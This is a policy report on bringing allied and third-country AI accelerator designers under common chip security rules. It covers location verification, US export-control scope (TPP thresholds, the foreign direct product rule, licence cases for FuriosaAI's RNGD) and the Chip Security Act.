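# Bringing Allied and Third-Country AI Chip Designers Under Common Hardware Rules

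## What common rules for AI chips would require, and who designs chips outside the United States

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic behind AI models in data centres. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia; other companies sell theirs as tensor or neural processing units. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology.

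*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though any such figure depends on guesses about undetected smuggling. C4ADS, an organisation that investigates illicit networks, has traced some of the routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to follow restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and through transshipment in Southeast Asia. It finds that buyers exploit gaps in coordination between jurisdictions, which is the basic reason for wanting common rules.

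One proposed remedy is a chip security requirement, which would legally require that each accelerator be covered by some way of detecting diversion, whether through hardware, firmware, software or physical inspection. The US Congress is negotiating such a requirement, the Chip Security Act, as part of its annual defence bill. The debate has mostly concerned US companies because they sell most of the world's accelerators. But companies in South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Israel and India also design accelerators, and a rule that applied only to US companies would not cover them.

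### How an accelerator reaches a data centre

The designer is the company that conceives and sells the chip, usually without owning a factory. Its engineers lay out the circuits in specialised software, mostly from Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany. Designers often also license ready-made circuit blocks from companies such as Arm in Britain. Two companies may share the design work. According to the research group Epoch AI, Google devises the architecture of its tensor processing units, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders.

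Those orders go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce it. The memory and processor must then be joined in one package, a step TSMC also dominates.

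The finished part goes to a server maker, which mounts it on a board with power, cooling and networking. Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, seem to make most Nvidia servers. A distributor and a reseller may then handle the machine before a data centre installs it. Tavenner notes that each of these sales gives smugglers an opportunity.

A British accelerator could be designed with American software, made in Taiwan with Korean memory, installed in a server in Malaysia and used in a data centre in the Gulf, without ever entering Britain. The security function would have to be put in place along the way, by people who are not all within one government's territory. The designer writes the firmware, someone in the factory or test house loads a secret key into the chip, and the data centre operator keeps the machine connected so that it can respond to queries about itself.

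Koopmanschap and Barten argue that because so few plants make AI chips, authorities could track every new accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and in the worst case halt production. A small foreign designer has to use much the same plants as Nvidia, so it can't easily avoid notice. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are most of what an official has to deal with here.

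### What the rules would ask of a chip

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is. In the most discussed version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area down. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a diverted chip can appear farther from a server than it is, but not nearer. The main weakness is that anyone who extracts the key can reply from anywhere.

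In attestation, the chip uses the same kind of key to sign a statement about itself, such as its identity or the firmware it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more ambitious functions that build on this, such as chips that could report how much computing a training run used or that would stop working without a current licence. The least ambitious measures are inventories, in which owners account for their chips by serial number, and inspections, in which someone checks the chips in person.

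These methods differ a good deal in what they can prove. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose work Tavenner reports, compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and the timed-reply check met all four tests. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up leads, and concede that timed replies have serious limitations. Inspections also depend on surprise. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the bill, fairly points out that "periodic" audits give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

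How soon a mechanism could be ready matters as much as how strong it is. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists methods that could be in place in about a year. By contrast, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by engineering maturity and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least developed. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop circuits that reliably count a chip's operations, on an estimate Ansari cites, and the circuits would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. A common rule written today would have to start with location checks and inspections.

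"Common rules" means three things in every jurisdiction: the same minimum duty, a way to verify that companies meet it, and a penalty if they don't. If any one is missing, the other two have little effect. If a country adopts the duty but takes its designers' word that they comply, it becomes the obvious place to buy untracked chips. The result is not much better if a country verifies compliance carefully but fines a company less than it earned on the sale.

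Common rules could set the same minimum duty for every designer without requiring the same device. Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, on-site audits or inventories count as a chip security mechanism alongside hardware, firmware and software. A start-up that ships a few hundred accelerators a year could have its chips counted by hand and wait until its next design to add a location check. Verification gets harder once the chips go abroad, because an inspector from Seoul has no right to enter a data centre in Jakarta unless Indonesia, or at least the customer's contract, allows it.

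### Which chips count

Common rules also need a common line between the chips they cover and the chips they leave alone. The obvious candidate already exists in the US control list, where the entry numbered 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is:

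TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its peak, multiply two numbers and add a third, the operation that dominates AI work. The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the larger number being multiplied. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value the formula gives across them. The rates used are for dense calculations, without the shortcuts some chips take when many of the numbers are zero.

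The second measure is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area takes in only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern manufacturing processes.

A chip falls in the top tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A chip rated at 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of exactly 4,800 (600 × 8), as does one rated at 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is near 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

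The density threshold covers smaller chips that a buyer could connect in large numbers. A chip also falls in the top tier if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For example, a data-centre chip that performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1,600. If its die measures 270 square millimetres, its density is about 5.93 and it falls in the top tier. If the die measures 500 square millimetres, the density is 3.2 and the chip falls in the lower tier, 3A090.b. At 600 square millimetres, it falls in neither tier.

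These formulas suit a group of governments because any ministry can apply them from a data sheet and a die measurement. BIS still uses the same unit. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips uses a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A chip falls outside both tiers if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. This probably exempts much of what smaller companies sell for cameras, cars and factory machines. TPP can also understate a chip's usefulness because it leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Many of the newer designers are seeking customers who need chips for that purpose.

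### Shipments and markets

An export control applies when someone wants to send a controlled item across a border, and it requires them to get permission or meet conditions first. US law goes further than most by also covering reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, provided that the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within the legal reach of the US rules. A rule discussed later extends this reach to some goods made abroad with US technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a foreign data centre that starts supplying large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China can need a licence for chips it installed long before. That rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official term.

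A product rule instead applies when goods are placed on a market. Under European safety law, for example, a manufacturer or importer that first supplies a toy or a radio in the European Union must make sure that it meets the requirements, wherever the factory is. Authorities can order sellers to withdraw products that do not comply. A product rule treats domestic and foreign companies alike, so a Korean rule for accelerators would apply to Nvidia's sales in Korea as much as to those of a Korean start-up. Such a rule generally does not cover goods intended only for customers in other countries.

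A Korean designer might have its chips made at a foundry in Taiwan. If it sells them to a data centre in Seoul, a Korean product rule applies but a Korean export control does not, because the chips stay in Korea. If the chips instead go straight from Taiwan to a server maker in Malaysia, neither rule applies to them, because they never enter Korea. Only the design file left Korea. To cover that sale, Korea would have to regulate the transfer of the design, the brokering of the deal or the conduct of the company itself, or else rely on Taiwan or the United States to act.

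This second case is not unusual, because many designers have their chips made abroad. A government can therefore pass a chip security law that looks complete and still miss its own designers' exports. An official checking whether a country is "covered" should ask about both kinds of sale.

### Who the designers are, and how much they supply

The table lists one or two prominent designers for each jurisdiction. It is a rough guide, because some of these companies already sell accelerators and others are still bringing a first product to market.

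| Jurisdiction | Designers | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Rebellions, FuriosaAI | Data-centre chips for running finished models |
| Japan | Preferred Networks, Fujitsu | Accelerators; processors for supercomputers and data centres |
| United Kingdom | Graphcore, Fractile | SoftBank of Japan bought Graphcore in 2024 |
| European Union | Axelera AI (Netherlands), VSORA (France) | Axelera began with chips for devices outside data centres |
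| Canada | Tenstorrent, Taalas | Both began in Toronto |
| Israel | Habana Labs, NextSilicon | Intel of the United States bought Habana in 2019 |
| India | Krutrim | Announced AI chip designs in 2024 |

Rules would classify some chip designers differently depending on whether they went by the designer's headquarters, its parent's headquarters or the place of the design work. Graphcore's engineers are largely in Britain, and its owner is in Tokyo. Amazon's accelerators come from Annapurna Labs, which began as an Israeli company and still has engineers in Israel, yet every count lists them as American.

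There is no good estimate of the share of the world's AI computing power supplied by designers outside the United States and China. The best public data come from Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Sales* tracks four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and China's Huawei. Epoch AI says these five account for "the large majority of global AI compute capacity". It has since added Cambricon, also Chinese, but gives no figure for any other designer.

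Voronoi's data graphic *Ranked* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million "H100 equivalents" for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. (An H100 equivalent is as much peak 8-bit computing as one H100 provides.) The four American companies account for about 97% of the total. The remaining 3% is all Huawei, because the total covers only these five companies. A Korean or British designer would have had to ship about 45,000 H100 equivalents in those three months to equal 1% of the total.

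Citations in research papers are a cruder indicator. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts citations of AI chips in the open research literature and finds Nvidia still dominant. The challengers it describes as gaining ground are American or Chinese. Between 2025 and 2026, citations rose from 741 to 998 for Apple, from 251 to 472 for AMD and from 137 to 213 for Huawei's Ascend 910. Citations do not measure market share, and they would miss a chip that serves commercial customers but never appears in a paper. Still, all the available evidence suggests that allied and third-country designers have a small share, very likely a few per cent at most. Part of whatever Epoch AI leaves out must also belong to American designers it does not track, such as Microsoft and Meta.

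### Whether designers this small matter

The main argument for leaving these designers out is that BIS and its counterparts have few inspectors, and the known smuggling involves American chips. If we crudely assume that each of the 450,000 or so smuggled chips in Tavenner's estimate was equivalent to about one H100, a foreign designer with 1% of the tracked market would need two and a half years to ship the same amount to all its customers, including lawful ones. Compliance may also be a far greater burden for a start-up than for Nvidia, and governments that have spent public money on a national chip industry will be reluctant to add to its costs.

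The case for including chip designers outside the United States now is that buyers can switch. If American accelerators report their location and a rival's don't, anyone who dislikes the reporting, for good reasons or bad, has a motive to buy the rival's. O'Gara and colleagues want consistent rules across nations to prevent this kind of regulatory arbitrage, in which buyers go wherever the rules are weakest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, makes a related argument that broad American export restrictions push buyers towards Chinese chips, while location checks would let the United States sell more freely. That argument supports location checks in general, but it also shows the limit of allied rules, because a buyer willing to use a different chip can go to Huawei as well as to a Korean start-up.

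Buyers probably could not switch to a small chip designer very quickly. The designer would need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory from the same few suppliers that already serve Nvidia and Google, and its new customers would have to adapt their software. Going from a few thousand chips to a few hundred thousand would take time, and the foundry would know about the increase early.

Rules are slow to take effect too, and this seems the better argument for acting early. A function in the silicon has to be in the design before the foundry makes the chip, and chips sold without it stay in service for years. Ansari warns that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for hardware rules to work only for about as long as the harder mechanisms take to develop. If a government waits until its designers are important, its rules will miss the chips that made them important and apply only from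 the next generation.

That is a reason to bring small designers under the duty now, but hardly a reason to spend much enforcement effort on them yet. If the duty started at a TPP threshold and could be met through inspections when volumes are small, it would be a fairly light burden on a start-up today and would already apply if its sales grew quickly.

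## Checking whether US export law already reaches a foreign-designed chip

A Korean accelerator shipped directly from a Taiwanese foundry to a server maker in Malaysia can fall outside both kinds of Korean law, but American law probably still covers it. The EAR apply to many products that no American designed, made or sold. An official who wants common rules should find out which accelerators the EAR already cover before asking any parliament for a new statute.

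Whether a chip is subject to the EAR is a separate question from whether a particular sale of it needs a licence, though people often confuse the two. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which settles the first question, expressly states that being subject to the EAR does not automatically mean a licence is required. Data-centre accelerators from allied countries are nearly always subject to the EAR, but most sales of them between allies do not need a licence.

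### US origin and US content

An item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States, even in transit between two other countries, or if it is of US origin, wherever it is now. Both rules can cover foreign-designed chips. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, and a British accelerator fabricated there would remain a US-origin item even after it left the country. A shipment of Korean accelerators that is transferred between planes in Alaska is subject to the EAR while it is there.

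If a chip is made abroad and never enters the United States, the next thing to check is how much American content it contains. Under the de minimis rule, US content does not bring a foreign product under the EAR if the controlled portion makes up 25% or less of the product's value. The limit is 10% for products going to a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. "Controlled" content means, roughly, parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination.

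Suppose a Korean accelerator card sells for $10,000 and contains $1,500 of controlled American parts. The American share is 15%, which is under the 25% limit for Saudi Arabia but over the lower limit for Iran. Design software and factory machines don't count toward the share because they aren't part of the card. The most expensive part after the processor is usually the high-bandwidth memory, which mostly comes from Korea. Few foreign accelerators would exceed 25%.

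The de minimis calculation matters more for a foreign-built server containing Nvidia processors, and the November 2026 rule on remote access has tightened it for these servers. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller who knows that the server will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies can no longer rely on the de minimis limits, and the American chips inside remain controlled.

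### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule covers foreign accelerators based on the tools used to make them, not on what they contain. The EAR contain several such rules, including ones for satellites and for Russia. The one for advanced computing, section 734.9(h), applies only if a chip meets both its product scope and its destination scope.

A chip can meet the product scope in two ways, and both require it to be on a list of outputs. The list includes items under 3A090 and 4A090, the technology for making those items, and entries ending in ".z". BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created the .z entries for products, such as encryption hardware, that belong under another heading of the control list but also match the description of an advanced AI chip or contain one.

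The first way a chip can qualify is through its design, if the chip is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. BIS's reference table *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product "produced directly by the use of technology or software". The listed inputs include broad, lightly controlled categories such as 3D991 and 3E991, which can cover commercial chip-design software. BIS used those two entries when it briefly restricted sales of such software to China in 2025.

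Second, the chip qualifies if it comes from "any complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" outside the United States that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is equipment "essential to the 'production' of an item, including testing 'equipment'". It can be "made in the U.S. or a foreign country".

A single machine can bring a chip within the product scope. For example, an American company might design an etching tool, which cuts patterns into the silicon, and assemble it in Malaysia. A foundry in Taiwan then uses the tool for a few of the hundreds of steps in making a wafer. Because the tool is the direct product of US technology and is essential to production, every accelerator cut from that wafer meets the product scope, even if the chip's designer has never heard of the tool. The test doesn't require calculating a percentage.

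The destination scope is now easy to check. It is met when the seller has "knowledge" that the chip is "destined to any location worldwide", or will go into a computer or other equipment that is. Every chip is destined to some location, so in practice this condition excludes no chips.

The rule also covers the technology for producing a 3A090 chip, which is on the output list. A design file that engineers in Seoul created with American software can therefore be subject to the EAR when they send it to Taiwan. Without the rule, Korean export law might be the only control on that transfer. Being subject to the EAR does not necessarily mean that sending the file requires a licence.

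### Designing US technology out

To escape the product scope, a designer would have to avoid both routes. Siemens, the obvious alternative to Synopsys and Cadence for software, got its chip-design business by buying Mentor Graphics of Oregon, and German ownership does not change the origin of software written in the United States. A designer could perhaps assemble a set of tools from smaller European, Japanese or Chinese suppliers, but would lose considerable time and quality.

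Even then, the designer doesn't control the factory. TSMC's and Samsung's advanced plants are full of machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and even ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced lithography machines in San Diego. One essential American machine is enough to bring a chip under the second route. No foundry offers leading-edge production to outside customers without any, so an allied start-up can't avoid this route for now.

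Huawei is the best test of this, since it has been on a US blacklist since 2019 and has strong reason to avoid American technology. Yet in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators risks breaching US export controls, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a bulletin from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS evidently still thought the chips were produced with American software or machines. If Huawei hasn't escaped the rule with the Chinese state's backing, a company that has TSMC make its chips won't either.

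The rule's reach could change. China is building its own chipmaking machines, and heavy use of the rule gives other countries a reason to want them too. But escaping the rule would require a whole production line of such machines, including the test equipment.

In a doubtful case, an official can ask the foundry. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states that its product would be subject to the EAR under one of these rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the certificate for advanced chips to help companies check their supply chains, and signing it is voluntary. Under the EAR, a BIS letter classifying the chip "may not be relied upon" to show that the chip is subject to the regulations.

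### How the rule became worldwide

The controls have covered a broad range of products from the start, and most changes have been to the destinations covered. The October 2022 controls were aimed at China. The first version of 3A090 used a test based on both a chip's computing power and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower links. The 2023 rule replaced that test with the current two tiers.

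It also extended the controls to three lists of countries. Country Group D:1 covers countries of national-security concern, D:4 covers those of missile-technology concern, including Saudi Arabia and most of the Gulf, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. Countries that also belong to A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners, were exempt. A:5 includes South Korea, Japan, Britain, Canada, India and most EU members.

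A headquarters test has also applied since 17 November 2023. A buyer needs a licence, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS gave the example of a cloud company headquartered in China and operating elsewhere. Even so, the August 2024 reference table shows that an allied chip sold to an allied customer was generally not subject to the EAR under this rule.

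That ended on paper in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule rewrote section 734.9(h), the source of the phrase "any location worldwide", and added a worldwide licence requirement for top-tier chips, with exceptions for close allies. BIS acknowledged in the official text that it was imposing "new global requirements" on a fast-moving industry, and delayed compliance until 15 May 2025.

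Compliance with the rule never began. On 13 May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, however. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) decision requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, records the Commerce Department's admission that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also found that the promise not to enforce the rule counted as a rule under the Act, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

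In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) thought GAO's decision probably had little practical effect, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. The decision did add to the confusion. In June 2026, the eCFR's *Regional stability* section still listed the worldwide licence requirement. An official who read only the Code that month would have concluded that a Korean company needed a US licence to sell a Korean chip in Korea.

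Exporters were unsure whether BIS's promise not to enforce the worldwide license requirement also covered the headquarters test, because the Diffusion Rule had put both in the same paragraph. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, explained that the test dated from 2023, so the promise did not cover sales to buyers with Chinese parent companies. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that sales of servers and other products containing top-tier chips to these buyers were not covered either.

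On 19 November 2026, the rule on remote access formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on AI model weights and several licence exceptions. It returned the licence requirement for accelerators to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a foreign government that wants it changed may need to talk to more than BIS.

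The wording quoted above dates from April 2026. The November rule amended the same part of the regulations, but Morrison Foerster report that it kept the worldwide destination scope of section 734.9(h). The rule is interim, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still narrow it. As things stand, a Korean accelerator in a Korean data centre is subject to the EAR, but nobody needs a licence to put it there.

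Even without a licence, that status means US law also applies if the data centre later resells the chip to a buyer in Riyadh.

### Classifying a real chip

FuriosaAI's RNGD (pronounced "renegade") makes a good test case, because the company designs it in Seoul, TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan and nothing about it is obviously American. FuriosaAI advertises 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so:

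TPP = 512 × 8 = 4,096

The result is the same at other precisions (256 × 16 is also 4,096) because RNGD's rate halves when the bit length doubles. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's H100 figure and below 4,800, so RNGD does not reach the top tier on computing power alone.

It still has to pass the density threshold. The die area usually given for RNGD is 653 square millimetres, so:

Performance density = 4,096 ÷ 653 ≈ 6.27

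Since the threshold is 5.92, RNGD falls in 3A090.a, alongside chips several times as powerful. The exemption for products not designed or marketed for data centres does not apply, because RNGD is marketed for them. A server built around the chip falls under 4A090.

At the same speed, a die 6% larger, or more than about 692 square millimetres, would bring the density under 5.92 and put the chip in the lower tier, 3A090.b. An official should therefore get the die area in writing from the company. A larger die would not take the chip out of both tiers, since lithography machines print at most about 858 square millimetres at once, and a single die of that size would still have a density of 4.8. The tier matters because the February 2025 text of 3A090, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out these tiers, made some licence exceptions available to data-centre chips in the lower tier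 but not to those in the upper one.

Jurisdiction is less open to dispute. RNGD is not of US origin and very probably has little American content, but it falls within the product scope because of the machines TSMC uses to make it.

### Three sales

In the simplest case, FuriosaAI sells RNGD cards to a Korean data-centre operator. The chips are subject to the EAR, but Korea is not on any of the lists that trigger a licence, so the sale usually doesn't need one. The headquarters test still applies in Korea, however, so the sale needs a licence if the operator's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. It also needs one if FuriosaAI knows that the data centre will exceed the remote-access threshold, about 2,930 RNGD chips, in serving companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Linked data centres count together towards that threshold.

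A sale to a Saudi buyer needs a licence because Saudi Arabia is in group D:4. Whoever ships the chips must apply for it, so a Korean company would have to ask the US government for permission to send Korean-designed chips from Taiwan to Riyadh. If the die were 700 square millimetres instead of 653, the company could probably ship without applying, under a licence exception called Advanced Computing Authorized.

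The third buyer is the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The 2023 headquarters test and the requirement for Malaysia that took effect in November 2026 each require a licence for this sale. The new requirement exempts companies whose ultimate parent is American, but this buyer's parent is Chinese. It is hard to find out who the parent is, especially if a local reseller places the order, and Rosenbaum and Levitt advise sellers to look into their customers' corporate structure.

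A different ownership rule may confuse anyone reading the regulations on this sale. The Entity List names companies that need special permission to receive US-controlled goods, and in 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. That wording still appeared in the April 2026 text of section 734.9, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the change suspended until 10 January 2027. The headquarters test is separate and remains in force.

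| Sale of RNGD | August 2024 | On paper, mid-2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a Korean operator in Korea | Not subject to the EAR under this rule | Licence or exception needed, but BIS did not enforce this | Subject to the EAR, no licence needed |
| To a Saudi buyer | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| To a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed on two grounds |

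The shipment from Taiwan to a Malaysian server maker, which Korean law could not reach, now also needs a US licence unless the maker or the end user is American-owned or an exception applies. Before 19 November, it would generally have gone through without one because BIS's policy was not to enforce the worldwide requirement.

### Approved and authorised designers

One part of US law already sorts foreign designers by how much BIS trusts them. In late 2024 and January 2025, BIS faced the problem that foundries often couldn't tell what a chip was for and had to rely on the customer's description, so a customer could pass off an AI accelerator as something harmless. The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 therefore required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip they want to ship, broadly one made on a 16-nanometre process or better, is a 3A090.a data-centre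 chip.

To rebut the presumption, they can use the designer's own data sheet to show that the chip is below the thresholds if the designer is "approved" or "authorised". Otherwise the foundry, or a packaging company on an approved list, has to attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (the text gives no figure for 2028).

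Multiplying the density of the manufacturing process by the area of the die gives a quick estimate of the transistor count. If a process fits 150 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 30 billion and fails. A large processor for cars could exceed that without being an AI chip in any sense that matters here. The status is a way of showing that a chip is not controlled, so the designer of such a processor needs it far more than FuriosaAI does. FuriosaAI's RNGD falls under 3A090.a, and no data sheet can change that. The status gives no right to export an accelerator and does not certify security.

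An approved designer is a company that BIS has named in a supplement to the regulations. The first list, from January 2025, consisted mainly of large American companies, with some foreign ones such as MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Infineon of Germany, NXP of the Netherlands and Sony of Japan. It included none of the young accelerator companies in Korea, Britain or Canada. BIS can add companies that apply, so an official should check the current supplement for each company.

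Authorised status was easier to get. Until 13 April 2026 it covered every designer headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, provided the designer was not located in China, had no Chinese parent, and agreed to give the foundry certain information for BIS. Korean, Japanese, British, Canadian and Indian designers could qualify. Israel is in group A:6, so an Israeli designer could not, and would have had to seek approval instead.

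The automatic status lapsed on that date. A designer must now also have applied for approval, and its authorised status ends 180 days after it applies. One that applied on 13 April lost the status on 10 October unless BIS had approved it by then. A small company that missed the change, or is still waiting for an answer, has to rely on the transistor count.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule gives designers fewer ways to rebut the presumption if they are in places where the chips themselves need a licence. This should affect designers in Malaysia or the Gulf but not most of those in Korea, Japan or Britain, though Morrison Foerster note that where the ultimate parent is headquartered can also matter.

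Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly BIS enforces these rules. The designers' information goes through the foundry to BIS and is not public, and there is no public record when a foundry quietly turns down an order. The 2025 promise of non-enforcement covered only the Diffusion Rule, and BIS probably would not have tightened the presumption in November if it meant to ignore it. Enforcement probably depends mostly on the caution of TSMC and Samsung, which have a great deal to lose.

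The reporting may be the useful part of the scheme for common rules. Foundries already collect information about foreign designers and pass it to a government, which is much of what a verification system for small companies would need. But the information serves to classify chips, and the scheme doesn't require designers to build in a location check.

### Attaching a hardware duty to a shipment

The EAR govern whether a shipment may go ahead, and a chip with no security function can pass every step of the test. Under the present rules, BIS could require RNGD to report its location only as a condition of a licence or licence exception.

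US export licences can carry demanding conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on sales to China and Macau requires, among other things, that the buyer screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. It also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. Requiring every chip to answer a timed location query would be no more unusual than these conditions. But conditions written with American companies in mind can exclude foreign ones, since a Korean designer with no American customers would have a cap of zero.

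BIS could therefore impose a location check on the Saudi sale now. It has no existing requirement to which it could attach one for the Korean sale, a British chip sold in France, or a Japanese chip sold in Canada. Allied designers are likely to build up their business through sales like these last three.

BIS could fill the gap without Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises Commerce to require licences for controlled items. It would not have to extend its jurisdiction, since section 734.9(h) still applies worldwide. BIS could bring back a licence requirement for all destinations and exempt chips that have an approved security mechanism. It can also write to a single company to say that its foreign-made products are subject to the EAR and need a licence. The obstacle is political, as allied governments protested against a worldwide licence requirement in 2025 and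 BIS gave it up.

The other weakness is that the EAR apply mainly when someone ships, resells or changes the use of a chip, while a location check is useful only if the chip keeps responding for years. BIS is testing how far it can go beyond those events. Under the November rule, data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of these older deployments contestable. The threat may still work, because most operators will want to buy more chips.

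BIS can use a similar threat to enforce licence conditions against a foreign designer. It can't send inspectors into an office in Seoul without Korea's consent, but it can issue an order barring a company from dealing in items subject to the EAR, and TSMC would then have to stop supplying that company. This would probably put a start-up with one product out of business. The threat is credible against deliberate smuggling, but because the penalty is so severe, it is much less credible against a designer that delivers a firmware update six months late.

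For some chipmaking equipment, US law waives the licence requirement when the exporting country has put the same item on its control list and applies the same licensing policy. The accelerator provisions had no such clause in June 2026. If South Korea adopted a location-check duty at home, for example, nothing in those provisions would give Korean designers relief in return.

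## Writing a chip security requirement that covers foreign designs

BIS can currently demand a location check only as a condition of a licence or a licence exception. The Chip Security Act would require one for almost every shipment of accelerators outside the United States, including sales between allies. The Act is the obvious text to work from, although its drafters were thinking mainly of American chips.

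### From a short bill to a part of the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS. The House version from that month, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips sent abroad.

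The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a longer text in March 2026. It allowed a year and required chips to have a security mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable", as Rehman quotes it. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, by Huizenga (2026), a Republican representative from Michigan, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill. The revision drops the phrase about practicability, and the duty would apply only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department itself sends to Congress. A reluctant department could therefore shrink the duty by recommending very little.

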